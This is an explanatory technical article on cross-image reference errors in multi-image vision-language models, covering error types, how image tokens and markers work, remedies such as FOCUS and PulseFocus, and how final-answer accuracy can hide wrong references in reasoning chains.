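# Cross-image reference errors in multi-image reasoning

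## What counts as a cross-image reference error

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It makes a cross-image reference error when, while reasoning about several images, it confuses them and attributes an observation, object or comparison to an image that does not support it. For example, given photos of two kitchens, a model may describe a kettle correctly but place it in the wrong kitchen.

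The problem can arise whenever a model receives more than one image. *Vision*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to sending images to its Claude models, suggests multi-image requests for comparing pictures, asking about differences and working through the pages of a document. Some Claude models accept up to 600 images in a single request.

### How several images become one sequence

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Images must also be turned into vectors before the model can use them. A separate vision encoder cuts each image into small square patches and computes vectors for them, and a small network then converts those vectors to the size the language model expects. In the models described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this network compresses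 each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the design of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, in which the patch vectors then enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

Images take up a lot of that sequence. Claude models use one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Three such photos need 3,888, and the question about them may add fewer than ten. Older designs summarized images more coarsely. *Mantis* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024), a project that trained models on multi-image tasks, reports 576 tokens per image for LLaVA-type models and 64 for Idefics2.

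If a prompt refers to "Photo 2", the model must work out which visual tokens the phrase refers to, because the image itself carries no number. Jiang and colleagues argue that a good input format should mark the boundaries between images and state each image's serial number. In their format, "image 1:" comes first, followed by an opening marker, the visual tokens and a closing marker. Anthropic likewise advises users to put a short label such as "Image 1:" before each picture. It also notes that Claude receives no image metadata, so the model can't see a title or date stored in the file. Models do get some information about order and layout. Qwen3-VL, for instance, encodes the position of its tokens along axes of time, height and width. But the label "Image 2" and its picture are still separate items in the sequence that the model has to connect.

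### Reasoning chains and steps

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before they answer. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of science-Olympiad problems, describes the multi-image case formally. The model receives a question and a set of images I₁, …, Iₙ, with n at least 2, writes a series of steps s₁, …, sₘ, and then answers. Because the model writes one token at a time and each new token depends on the sequence so far, each step becomes part of the input for every later step.

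The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention, so benchmarks can divide the same text differently. A step may be one short observation about one photo or several sentences about all of them. *VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that judge other models' reasoning, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to group related sentences into steps.

Within a step, the model can refer to an image by number ("Photo 2"), position ("the last image"), description ("the kitchen with the blue kettle") or pronoun ("it"). The number or position is the image index. Jiang and colleagues use "co-reference" for the skill of mapping a phrase like "second image" to the actual picture, and they treat it as a prerequisite for comparing images.

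Each of these ways of naming an image can fail in some settings. "The right image" makes sense only if the pictures are side by side, but many models receive them one after another. "The last image" refers to a different picture once the user adds another. Anthropic's guide gives "Are these similar to the first two?" as a follow-up question that Claude can handle in a longer conversation, where "the first two" refers to images from earlier turns. A description works only if it fits a single image, and what "it" refers to depends on what the previous sentence was about.

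### Three photos and a question

One small example will serve throughout. Photo 1 shows a kitchen with a red kettle and two mugs. Photo 2 shows a kitchen with a blue kettle and three mugs. Photo 3 shows an office desk with one mug and no kettle. The question is "Which photo has the most mugs?" A correct chain might run:

1. Photo 1 shows a kitchen with a red kettle and two mugs.
2. Photo 2 shows a kitchen with a blue kettle and three mugs.
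3. Photo 3 shows an office desk with one mug.
4. Three is more than two or one, so the answer is Photo 2.

An **index swap** attributes a true observation to the wrong image in the set:

1. Photo 1 shows a kitchen with a blue kettle and three mugs.
2. Photo 2 shows a kitchen with a red kettle and two mugs.
3. Photo 3 shows an office desk with one mug.
4. Three is more than two or one, so the answer is Photo 1.

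Both kitchens exist exactly as described. Only the numbers have changed places, and they take the answer with them.

An **entity merge** treats objects or features from different images as one object, or as belonging to one image:

1. The kitchen has a red kettle, a blue kettle and five mugs.
2. The office desk has one mug.
3. The answer is the kitchen photo.

Here the answer treats two rooms as one and no longer identifies a specific photo. Merges can also be much smaller. "Photos 1 and 2 show the same kettle" treats two kettles as one but doesn't place any mug in the wrong photo.

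An **invented comparison** states a similarity or difference between images when at least one of them does not show the thing in question:

1. Photo 1 has two mugs and Photo 2 has three.
2. The kettle in Photo 3 is smaller than the one in Photo 2, and it has only one mug beside it.
3. The answer is Photo 2.

Photo 3 has no kettle, so there is nothing to compare, although the answer is right.

*Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses similar distinctions. It asks models to choose between a correct caption, a caption that belongs to the other image and a caption that combines the two. The two wrong captions correspond to an index swap and an entity merge. The nearest published case of an invented comparison is a looser match. *ReactBench* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations, includes an example in which a model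 described a kitchen in detail and then found no differences between the original picture and an edited version. The benchmark labels this "Cross-Image State Assimilation". The model did assert a false similarity, but both pictures show a kitchen, and the model may simply have missed the edit.

### Claims, images and a working test

A whole step is often too coarse a unit for deciding what went wrong. It helps to treat a step as a set of pairs (c, J), where c is a claim and J is the set of images it is about. The first step of the correct chain contains three claims, each paired with Photo 1: "shows a kitchen", "has a red kettle" and "has two mugs". "Photo 2 has more mugs than Photo 1" is a single claim paired with both photos.

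As a working test, a claim about one image is a candidate for an index swap if it is false of that image but true of another image in the set. "Photo 1 has three mugs" is a candidate because Photo 2 has three mugs and Photo 1 does not. "Photo 2 has four mugs" is not a candidate, because no photo in the set has four mugs.

The result depends on how finely one divides the claims. "Photo 2 has a red kettle and a blue kettle" is an entity merge. As a single claim it is true of no photo, so the test does not flag it. If it is split into a true claim about a blue kettle and a false one about a red kettle, the false one meets the test for a swap. The invented comparison raises a similar problem. "The kettle in Photo 3 is smaller" presupposes that Photo 3 has a kettle, which is false of Photo 3 but true of the other two. This doesn't matter for a benchmark that only marks steps as right or wrong,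 but one that counts swaps and merges separately needs a rule for dividing claims. A statement like "Photos 1 and 2 show the same kettle" is hard to divide this way because it concerns both photos.

### Where the test is ambiguous

"Photo 1 has a blue kettle" passes the test for a swap, but the text alone doesn't show whether a swap occurred. The model may have attributed the kettle in Photo 2 to Photo 1. It may also have attended to the right kettle and got the colour wrong, which would be a perception error, a misreading of what an image shows that involves no confusion with another image.

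The surrounding claims can make one explanation more likely. If the model wrote that Photo 1 has a blue kettle and three mugs, both details match Photo 2, so a swap is the simpler explanation. If it wrote that Photo 1 has a blue kettle and two mugs, only the colour doesn't fit Photo 1, so a misreading is more likely. Neither inference is certain, since a model could carry over a single feature from another image.

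Counts are worse in this respect. Suppose a model never confuses the photos but miscounts the mugs in one of them by one. The six possible errors are: one or three mugs for Photo 1, two or four for Photo 2, and none or two for Photo 3. Four of these match the correct count for another photo, so they pass the test for a swap even though none occurred. Anthropic warns that Claude's counts may be imprecise, especially with large numbers of small objects. The more the images in a set resemble one another, the more often a plain misreading will look like a swap. Removing Photo 2 from the set would rule out "Photo 1 has three mugs" as a possible swap, even if the model wrote it for exactly the same reason as before.

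The test can also miss a confusion. If both photos show kitchens and a model draws on Photo 2 while writing "Photo 1 shows a kitchen", the claim is true and nobody reading the chain will notice the mistake. When a reference is vague, a grader has to decide which photo the sentence is about before applying the test. For example, "The kitchen has three mugs" may be true of Photo 2 but false of Photo 1. A generous grader will choose the photo that makes the sentence true, and so find fewer errors than a strict one.

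### Perception errors and logical errors

Suppose Photos 1, 2 and 3 show two, three and one mugs. If a model says "Photo 2 has four mugs," it has probably made a perception error rather than a cross-image reference error, because no photo in the set has four. If it counts the mugs in each photo correctly but concludes that Photo 1 has the most, it has made a logical error. Rereading the photos would not fix this mistake, because the model already matched each count to the right photo.

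Published taxonomies classify reference errors differently. Ruan and colleagues have an "image confusion" task for entities tied to the wrong image and a separate task for wrong attributes such as colour or size. Chen and colleagues likewise separate "cross-image association failures" from failures of visual perception, and ask annotators to choose one primary cause for each error. If a model wrongly said "Photo 1 has a blue kettle", the annotator would partly have to guess which cause applied. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological reasoning, lists "Multi-Image Correspondence Error" as a perception error, alongside mistaking a red rope for a blue one, even though it defines the error as parsing the individual images but failing to align them. *MMErroR* (2026) sorts errors in reasoning chains about a single image into perception, knowledge, question comprehension and reasoning, so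 it has no category for a wrong image reference. If its scheme were applied to several images, an index swap would have to be filed under perception or reasoning. Percentages of "perception errors" from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, because some of those totals include confusions between images.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's last answer matches the reference, regardless of whether its reasoning steps are correct. Step-level evaluation instead scores each step in the chain. In the step-based tasks of Ruan and colleagues, for example, the judging model must label each step 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not.

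The chain in the invented comparison above would get full credit for final-answer accuracy, but its step labels would be 0, 1, 0. The labels for the chain with the index swap begin 1, 1, 0, and its last step is harder to label. "Three is more than two or one, so the answer is Photo 1" follows from the earlier steps but is false of the photos. A grader would label it 0 if checking only the inference, and 1 if checking the claim against the images.

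## How information from one image gets attached to another

### From separate images to a shared sequence

Many of the experiments below use Qwen2.5-VL models. Their vision encoder may process several images from a prompt together for efficiency, but *TestHallVQA* (2026), a benchmark based on scientific exams, explains that a mask stops the patches of one image from exchanging information with those of another. In these models, information can therefore pass between images only after the visual tokens reach the language model.

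The language model receives a single sequence. For the two kitchens and the office desk, this could be the visual tokens of Photo 1, then those of Photo 2 and Photo 3, and finally the question. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer every token gathers information from other tokens through an operation known as attention. Token q gives each token i a weight p(q, i), and the weights add up to 1. The result is a weighted sum:

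output(q) = Σ p(q, i) · v(i), over all i ≤ q

Here v(i) is a vector computed from token i. The condition i ≤ q means that a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, a rule called causal attention.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* that this rule lets later images draw on earlier ones, but not the reverse. The tokens of Photo 2 can contain information about the red kettle in Photo 1, but the tokens of Photo 1 can't contain anything from Photo 2. The question and the reasoning chain come last, so every word in them can draw on all three photos.

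Mixing can therefore happen in the visual tokens of a later image, or in the text when the model draws on the wrong image. Only mixing in the text can put Photo 2's blue kettle into Photo 1. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which a Qwen2.5-VL model stated that two images both showed a man riding a bicycle, although only the second did. The paper describes this as the second image contaminating the model's understanding of the first. But under causal attention the first image's visual tokens had no access to the second image, so the confusion must have arisen in the text that followed.

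Blocking all attention between images doesn't solve the problem. When Tian and colleagues tried it, accuracy became more even across image positions but fell overall. They suggest that the change took the models too far from their training conditions.

### What marks the boundary between images

The language model has three kinds of clue about where one image ends and the next begins: special marker tokens, position numbers and any labels in the text.

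Qwen2.5-VL puts a marker token before and after each image, while LLaVA-OneVision uses only line breaks. When Lee and colleagues removed the markers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its accuracy on Mantis-Eval, a set of 217 multi-image questions, fell from 59.91% to 53.46%, or 14 fewer correct answers. Accuracy was still only 53.92% when they replaced the markers with a different special token, so the model depends on the particular markers it saw in training.

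The markers seem to work as tags. An image's tokens attend strongly to their own image's marker and only weakly to the others, so that marker adds nearly the same term to all of their outputs. In one example, Image 3's marker contributed about 15 times as much to Image 3's tokens as Image 2's marker did, and about 30 times as much as Image 1's. Even with these tags, the attention maps showed tokens of one image attending to other images.

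Lee and colleagues then strengthened the markers by multiplying their internal vectors by a factor above 1. Because attention weights add up to 1, more attention to the markers leaves less for other images. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Image 3's attention to each of the earlier images fell by about half. Accuracy rose to 63.13% on Mantis-Eval, and from 37.31% to 42.42% on MuirBench, a benchmark of 2,600 multi-image questions. One corrected answer was an index swap in which the model had written "camels and polar bears" instead of following the image order, "polar bears and camels".

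Other models gained less. InternVL3-8B went from 36.88% to 36.92% on MuirBench, and a few scores on other benchmarks fell slightly. The researchers changed only the markers, so the experiment shows that markers affect accuracy. But stronger markers also tag each image more clearly, so the gain may not have come from less mixing.

Position numbers give the order of the images. In *Qwen2-VL* (2024), each visual token has three position numbers, one each for time, height and width. All tokens of a still image share the same time number, and each new stretch of text or image starts one above the highest number so far. Suppose five text tokens take positions 0 to 4 and an image of 36 by 36 visual tokens follows. The image gets time number 5 and height and width numbers from 5 to 40, and the next text starts at 41. A second image has higher numbers than the first, but the model still has to learn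 that people call it "the second image".

Lee and colleagues also tried giving each image its own time position, as the Qwen models do for video frames. With the markers in place, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on Mantis-Eval from 59.91% to 62.21%. With time positions but no markers, accuracy was only 53.92%, so the added order information couldn't replace the markers.

The architecture doesn't force the model to connect text labels such as "Photo 2:" to the right picture, so that link depends on what the model learned in training.

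### How a model keeps track of a source

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, studied a closely related problem by giving 11 open models an image with a caption that described something else, then asking what was in the image or what was in the caption. Their measure, selectivity, is the share of valid answers that report the requested source minus the share that report the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no preference, and −1 means the model always reports the wrong source. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1.

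The researchers then removed or swapped the markers in three of the best models. Selectivity fell but stayed above zero, even when the image and caption had each other's markers. The models could still rely on the content, because the vectors of image tokens and text tokens are very different. A simple classifier could separate them perfectly before the language model had processed them.

With this fallback, the models could still report what was in the image without markers, but their performance on captions fell to about chance. A caption is one of several pieces of text in the prompt, and little apart from its label identifies it as the caption. Removing the markers also made little difference when Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked to report "the text", but its performance dropped sharply when it was asked to report "the document".

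Two photos resemble the caption case more than the image case. Both consist of visual tokens, so the model can't use token type to identify Photo 1 and has to rely on markers, order and labels. This is an extrapolation, because Hua and colleagues didn't test pairs of images, but it fits the drop Lee and colleagues saw when they removed the markers. The evidence on labels is somewhat encouraging, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B still retrieved the right content almost every time when the image was labelled "Dax" and the caption "Wug".

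In a further experiment on where the model stores this information, Hua and colleagues ran a prompt with its markers and saved the internal vectors of the image and caption tokens. They then ran the prompt again without the markers but with the saved vectors in place. For captions, selectivity in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B recovered from near zero to around 0.6. The content tokens evidently already contained some information about the source from the markers.

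The team also reversed the attribution by training small vectors on 4,000 examples and adding them to the markers at a single layer. On 100 new examples, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's selectivity fell close to −1 across a broad range of early and middle layers. The model reported the caption when asked about the image and the image when asked about the caption, which is the same pattern as an index swap.

### Evidence of cross-image leakage

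In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues directly tested for mixing between images. They use "cross-image information leakage" to mean that visual elements from different images become entangled in a model's internal representations and responses.

Park and colleagues took 500 image pairs from VisMin, a dataset of images that differ in small ways. For each pair, the model had to pick the correct caption for one target image rather than the other image's caption or one that merged the two. The researchers compared the model's probabilities when it saw only the target image with its probabilities when it saw both.

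With one image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B tended to give the correct caption a high probability and the other two low ones. With two images, the probability distributions for all three captions centred near chance (one in three) and became almost indistinguishable. The probabilities of the merged caption and the other image's caption both rose, which looks more like a general failure to tell the captions apart than a preference for merging. Either mixing between the images or uncertainty about which image the question meant could cause that failure.

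Larger models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the merged caption more often when it saw both images. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it less often, but its accuracy fell from 85.30% to 76.66%. If every answer was one of the three options, Qwen3-VL-8B must have chosen the other image's caption more often, which would be a shift from entity merges towards index swaps.

In the best-known example, the model chose the right caption when shown only a picture of yellow tulips. When the researchers added a picture of red roses, it chose "yellow tulips and red roses". When the added picture showed blue irises instead, it chose "yellow tulips and blue irises", and with sunflowers it chose "yellow tulips and sunflowers".

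The wrong content changed with the other image, which suggests that the model wasn't just adding a flower it expected to see with tulips. This evidence is limited because the researchers built the merged caption from each pair, so the wrong option had to change too. A stricter test would also offer a caption with a flower from neither picture. Park and colleagues also give examples without answer options. When asked to describe one image of a pair, a model mentioned both bananas and oranges, whichever image it was asked about. These descriptions are closer to written reasoning, but they are selected examples and don't show how often the error occurs.

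Evidence from the models' internal representations is mixed. Park and colleagues averaged the final vectors of each image's tokens and measured how similar the averages were across images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, similarity rose from 0.340 when the model processed the images separately to 0.366 when it processed them together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, similarity barely changed, from 0.336 to 0.335, even though this model also became less accurate with two images, so the measure doesn't reliably track the errors.

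### FOCUS: one clear image at a time

Park and colleagues' remedy, FOCUS, needs no extra training. It runs the model several times with a different image clear each time, and then combines the results. When image i is the clear one, random noise goes into every other image j:

v′ⱼ = (1 − λ) · vⱼ + λ · u

Here vⱼ stands for the pixel values of image j, u is random noise between 0 and 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. All images keep their place in the sequence, so "the second image" still refers to the same position. From this input the model computes ℓᵢ, a set of scores (logits) for every possible next token. One more run, with noise in all the images, gives ℓ_noise. The final scores are:

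ℓ_final = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − α · ℓ_noise)

α sets the strength of the subtraction, which is meant to cancel the noise's own effect on what the model writes. For the three kitchen and office photos, FOCUS would need four runs. When only Photo 1 is clear, the blue kettle in Photo 2 is harder to see, so the model is less likely to place it in the wrong kitchen. At λ = 1, however, no run shows two clear photos, so any comparison between photos has to come from adding up the scores.

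FOCUS helped most on tests that ask a model to match captions to images:

| Test | Model | Without FOCUS | With FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, image score | InternVL3-2B | 6.25 | 27.25 |
| Winoground, image score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.75 | 58.50 |
| Winoground, image score | Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.75 | 70.50 |
| VisMin (objects and attributes), image score | InternVL3-2B | 29.96 | 74.33 |
| MuirBench, accuracy | Average of three models below 7B | 26.61 | 28.17 |
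| MuirBench, accuracy | Average of three models of 7B or 8B | 30.09 | 30.47 |
| MIRB, accuracy | Average of three models below 7B | 34.38 | 34.83 |
| MIRB, accuracy | Average of three models of 7B or 8B | 46.80 | 47.88 |

Winoground has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model earns a point on the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first image would score 0%. InternVL3-2B scored 6.25% before FOCUS was applied, which suggests that it often picked the same position regardless of the caption. FOCUS only raised its score to about chance, and that gain may come more from reduced position bias than from reduced leakage. The gains for the two Qwen models are better evidence of reduced leakage, because both started well above chance.

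The gains were small on MuirBench and MIRB, which cover a wider range of multi-image tasks. Perhaps leakage causes only a minority of the errors on these benchmarks, or perhaps FOCUS loses useful comparisons when it hides the other images. Park and colleagues' results show that models need to see images together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 38.18% on MIRB when it answered for each image separately and then combined its answers, compared with 50.53% when it saw all the images at once.

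The researchers also ran an ablation, testing FOCUS with parts left out. On a validation set from Mantis-Eval, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.19% with the full method, 71.43% without the noise in the other images and 61.90% without the subtraction. These percentages match 16, 15 and 13 correct answers out of 21, and 21 is about a tenth of Mantis-Eval, the share the researchers set aside for validation. If the set did have 21 questions, leaving out the noise lowered the score by one question and leaving out the subtraction lowered it by three. On the full test, the same model scored 70.05% both with and without FOCUS, and 69.12% with FOCUS but without the subtraction.

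FOCUS did less well in a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, who include three of the four people who developed it. They tried 81 settings of the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the best scored 58.53% on Mantis-Eval, below the unmodified model's 59.91%. The original study had reported that FOCUS raised the score from 55.30% to 58.99%. The two FOCUS scores differ by only one question, so the studies disagree mostly because the unmodified model got ten more questions right in the later one.

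### Attention while the model reasons

In a reasoning chain, the model has to draw on the right image at every step. Li (2026), in *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks*, examined whether InternVL3.5-8B does this on MuirBench. For each token k that the model wrote, Li added up the attention weights on all the visual tokens of image j:

a(k, j) = Σ p(k, i), over all visual tokens i of image j

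The model attended to the images in short bursts, which Li calls "pulses". These often didn't match the text. When the model wrote about "Image 2", for example, its attention was often spread almost evenly over all the images. Across the 2,600 questions, it also attended more to earlier images than to later ones, whatever the task.

Tian and colleagues found a different imbalance. They asked the same question about every image in a set and scored the answers by position. With ten images, the open model OpenFlamingo was right 51.84% of the time for the first image and 59.71% for the last. Most of the open models did better on later images and also gave them more attention in the final layer. GPT-4o was weakest in the middle. Li's study and this one used different models and measured attention at different depths, so both results may be right, but neither pattern holds for all models.

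Li's method, PulseFocus, makes the model alternate between "plan" blocks, where it selects the next image to examine, and "focus" blocks, where it describes that image. During a focus block, the method subtracts 2 from the raw attention scores of all the other images. This multiplies their weights, relative to the chosen image, by e⁻², or about 0.14, which greatly reduces their influence without eliminating it.

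Two examples show the intended effect of PulseFocus. In one, the model had to count the cars in six images. Without PulseFocus's change to attention, it counted only one of the two cars in Image 5 and one nonexistent car each in Images 2 and 6, for a total of three. With PulseFocus, it counted both cars in Image 5 and gave the correct total of two. In the other example, the model kept writing about Image 2 while most of its attention was on Image 1, and it wrongly concluded that Image 2 showed the target building. With PulseFocus, its attention followed the image it named, and it correctly found no match.

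The overall gains were smaller than these examples might suggest. InternVL3.5-8B rose from 56.81% to 57.88% on MuirBench and from 50.45% to 54.18% on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The two gains come from different versions of the method, one labelled for its attention change and the other for its limits on block length. Li lists the plan-and-focus format without the attention change as a comparison but reports no score for it, so it's unclear how much the attention change contributes. Li says the work is ongoing and its results may change.

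Attention to the right place may not be enough. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) studied models that accept a false statement about an image in their own reasoning. These models still attended to the object in question but almost never challenged the statement. Steering their attention didn't help, but training on examples of recovery did. The study covered false visual claims in general, not confusions between images, but a model could fail the same way after an index swap.

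### Other possible causes

These experiments don't settle what causes cross-image reference errors. Most of them score a chosen option or a short answer, so they can't show how often leakage produces a wrong step in a reasoning chain. They also mainly use open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, because changing markers or attention requires access to a model's internals. However, Lee and colleagues tested their method on InternVL3-78B, where it raised accuracy on Mantis-Eval from 74.65% to 76.50%, a gain of four correct answers.

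One rival explanation is the length of the input. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 on counting objects across ten images. The models counted better when neighbouring visual tokens were averaged to cut their number to a quarter or an eighth. Blurring the images without shortening the sequence didn't bring the same benefit. Das and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with long sequences rather than with the number of images.

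This doesn't rule out leakage, since a shorter sequence also contains fewer tokens from the wrong images. Length is also a less convincing explanation for Park and colleagues' results, where adding just one image caused confusion.

Not all attention between images is harmful. Das and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B with this attention blocked in different layers. On a task of finding the odd one out, the model scored 50.9% with attention blocked in the later half of its layers, 28.8% in the earlier half and 20.9% in all of them. Some exchange between images seems necessary in the early layers. Yet Lee and colleagues got their best results by strengthening the markers in the first four layers, which reduces that exchange. The two results may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues only weakened the exchange while Das and colleagues removed it.

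The problem may also extend beyond multi-image input. Even with one image, a model has to keep each feature with the right object, which researchers call the binding problem. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models do this with internal indices based on each object's location, and traced binding errors to failures of those indices. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes a similar failure in a Raven matrix, a puzzle made of a grid of shapes. When asked to describe the objects in one block of the grid, a model combined elements from neighbouring blocks into a single object. This resembles an entity merge, but it happened within one image, so better markers between images would not help.

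## Why a correct final answer can hide a wrong reference

A model can confuse two photos and still answer correctly. The simplest reason is that many questions don't depend on which photo is which.

### Questions that a swap leaves unchanged

In the running example, Photo 1 shows two mugs, Photo 2 shows three and Photo 3 shows one. The total is six no matter how the model labels the photos, and the red and blue kettles differ in colour no matter which kitchen comes first. The answer to such a question is a symmetric function of the images, so f(x₁, x₂, x₃) has the same value for any ordering of the image contents x₁, x₂ and x₃. A reasoning chain can therefore attribute every observation to the wrong photo and still be scored as correct.

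Questions about a particular photo are more sensitive, but even they don't catch every swap. There are six ways to match the contents of three photos to three numbers, and five of them are wrong. This table counts how many of the five still lead to the right answer if the model makes no other mistake:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong matchings that still give it |
|---|---|---|
| How many mugs are there in total? | Six | 5 of 5 |
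| Do the two kettles differ in colour? | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Does Photo 2 have more mugs than Photo 3? | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Which photo has the most mugs? | Photo 2 | 1 of 5 |

Entity merges go undetected on a different set of questions. If a model merges the two kitchens into one room with five mugs, the total is still six, but the number of different kitchens falls from two to one. An index swap would change neither answer. The mix of questions in a benchmark determines which reference errors can lower its scores.

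Whether two pictures differ is another symmetric question. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of photographs made to differ by recolouring, removing or moving objects. On pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed 92.5% of the time but scored only 58.3% on a measure of how well its written reasoning matched the visual evidence. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3%. These gaps include perception errors as well as confusions between the two pictures.

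The researchers also asked each model, in separate questions, whether a pair was the same and whether it was different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. One of two contradictory answers is always correct, so a benchmark that asked only one of the questions would mark the model correct on some of these pairs.

### Cancelling errors and lucky guesses

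Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose Photo 2 has the most mugs, but a model swaps Photos 1 and 2 in its descriptions and attributes the most mugs to Photo 1. If it swaps them again in its conclusion, it answers "Photo 2", which is correct. On a yes/no question, any second error that flips the answer makes it correct again.

Two reversals that cancel out are probably a minor cause of hidden errors when errors are rare. If each of two steps independently reverses the answer 10% of the time, 19% of chains contain at least one reversal but only 1% contain two, so about one in 19 of the faulty chains would end correctly.

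Guessing matters more, because a model that has lost track of its images still has a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly and a 50% chance on a yes/no question. Some benchmarks, including MuirBench, add unanswerable questions partly for this reason. Models can also beat chance without seeing the images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from a set of spatial tasks and found that some scores stayed above chance because the models kept giving the same answer, which was often correct.

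*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) measured premature answers by giving models the visual evidence for a question in stages. Excluding correct answers that came before the relevant evidence lowered average accuracy from 40.1% to 28.7%, and Gemini-3.7-Flash's accuracy from 83.0% to 58.8%. A correct guess isn't itself a reference error, but the steps around it can name the wrong images without lowering the score.

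### When one image is enough

Photo 2 shows a blue kettle, so a model can answer "Is there a blue kettle in any of these photos?" from that photo alone. It could confuse the other two photos completely and still be right.

Such questions are common. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks. They first removed items that four open models could all answer from one image. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then reviewed the rest and named any single image that was enough to answer the question, and a person resolved their disagreements. Of all the items, 21.2% could be answered from one image and another 3.0% from the question text alone. The combined share was 55.8% in MaRVL, where the model checks a statement against two images, and between 28% and 54% in MuirBench, Q-Bench2 and MIRB. The MuirBench and MIRB results in the previous section therefore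 include many questions that a model could answer without relating the images.

The verdicts involve some judgement. Human reviewers agreed with them 82.6% of the time on a sample of 1,000 items, which is about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. But a separate experiment supports the distinction. The researchers turned some or all of the images grey and calculated how much of the benefit of seeing every image a model got from seeing just one:

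ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

Across 23 open models, the median ρ was 0.78 on items the audit had rejected because they could be answered from one image or the text alone, and 0.18 on items it had kept.

Wrong answers aren't a reliable sign of reference errors either. On the items that did need several images, 84.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers repeated an answer it had given when only one image was visible. A wrong option chosen at random would have matched one of those answers 46.2% of the time. Many of these failures may come from ignoring images rather than mixing them up. Failures also aren't confined to small models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.9% on 400 hard items that the researchers checked by hand.

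### Answers that don't depend on the written steps

The examples so far assume that a model's answer follows from its reasoning chain, which isn't always true. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models often favour their final answer before the first step or within the first few. If a model then mixes up two images in step five, the error may not change the answer.

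A model's answer can also improve while its written reasoning stays the same. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) presents a method that keeps the reasoning fixed and shifts a limited amount of attention from the text to relevant parts of the image as the model answers. This raised accuracy on several benchmarks, but any errors in the reasoning remained, even when the answer became correct.

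*Seeing Is Not Checking* gives some idea of how often a right answer follows a false step. The researchers inserted one false sentence, implying a specific wrong answer, at the start of a model's reasoning about a single image. They counted only questions that the model could otherwise answer. Across ten open models, the final answer was still correct for 49.8% of questions about natural scenes, 69.1% about charts and 77.6% about mathematics problems shown as images. With a neutral sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94% to 96%. Some models may have corrected the false sentence later in their reasoning, so some of these correct answers may not hide an error.

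The result is similar for text. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label each step in 437 chains of reasoning about written passages. Of the chains with at least one step that the passage didn't support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure may not hold for ordinary chains, because the researchers chose ones on which automatic judges had disagreed. The error type "confusion" includes attaching a fact to the wrong entity, which is the closest textual equivalent of an index swap.

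### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much final-answer accuracy can hide. Suppose that 30% of a model's chains contain a reference error. Chains without one end correctly 90% of the time, and chains with one end correctly 60% of the time. If r is the share of chains with an error, and a and b are the accuracies without and with one, then:

accuracy = (1 − r) · a + r · b = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81

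share of correct answers with a reference error = r · b / accuracy = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 22%

The model scores 81%, but more than a fifth of its correct answers come with a faulty chain. Both figures depend heavily on b, which varies by question. The next table keeps a at 90% and varies b. Its last column shows what would happen if the model made reference errors in only 10% of its chains.

| Illustrative case | b | Accuracy when r = 30% | Correct answers with a reference error | Accuracy when r = 10% |
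|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swap never changes the answer | 90% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| The example above | 60% | 81% | 22% | 87% |
| After an error, the model guesses among four options | 25% | 70.5% | 11% | 83.5% |
| "Which image?" questions, where a swap usually changes the answer | 10% | 66% | 5% | 82% |

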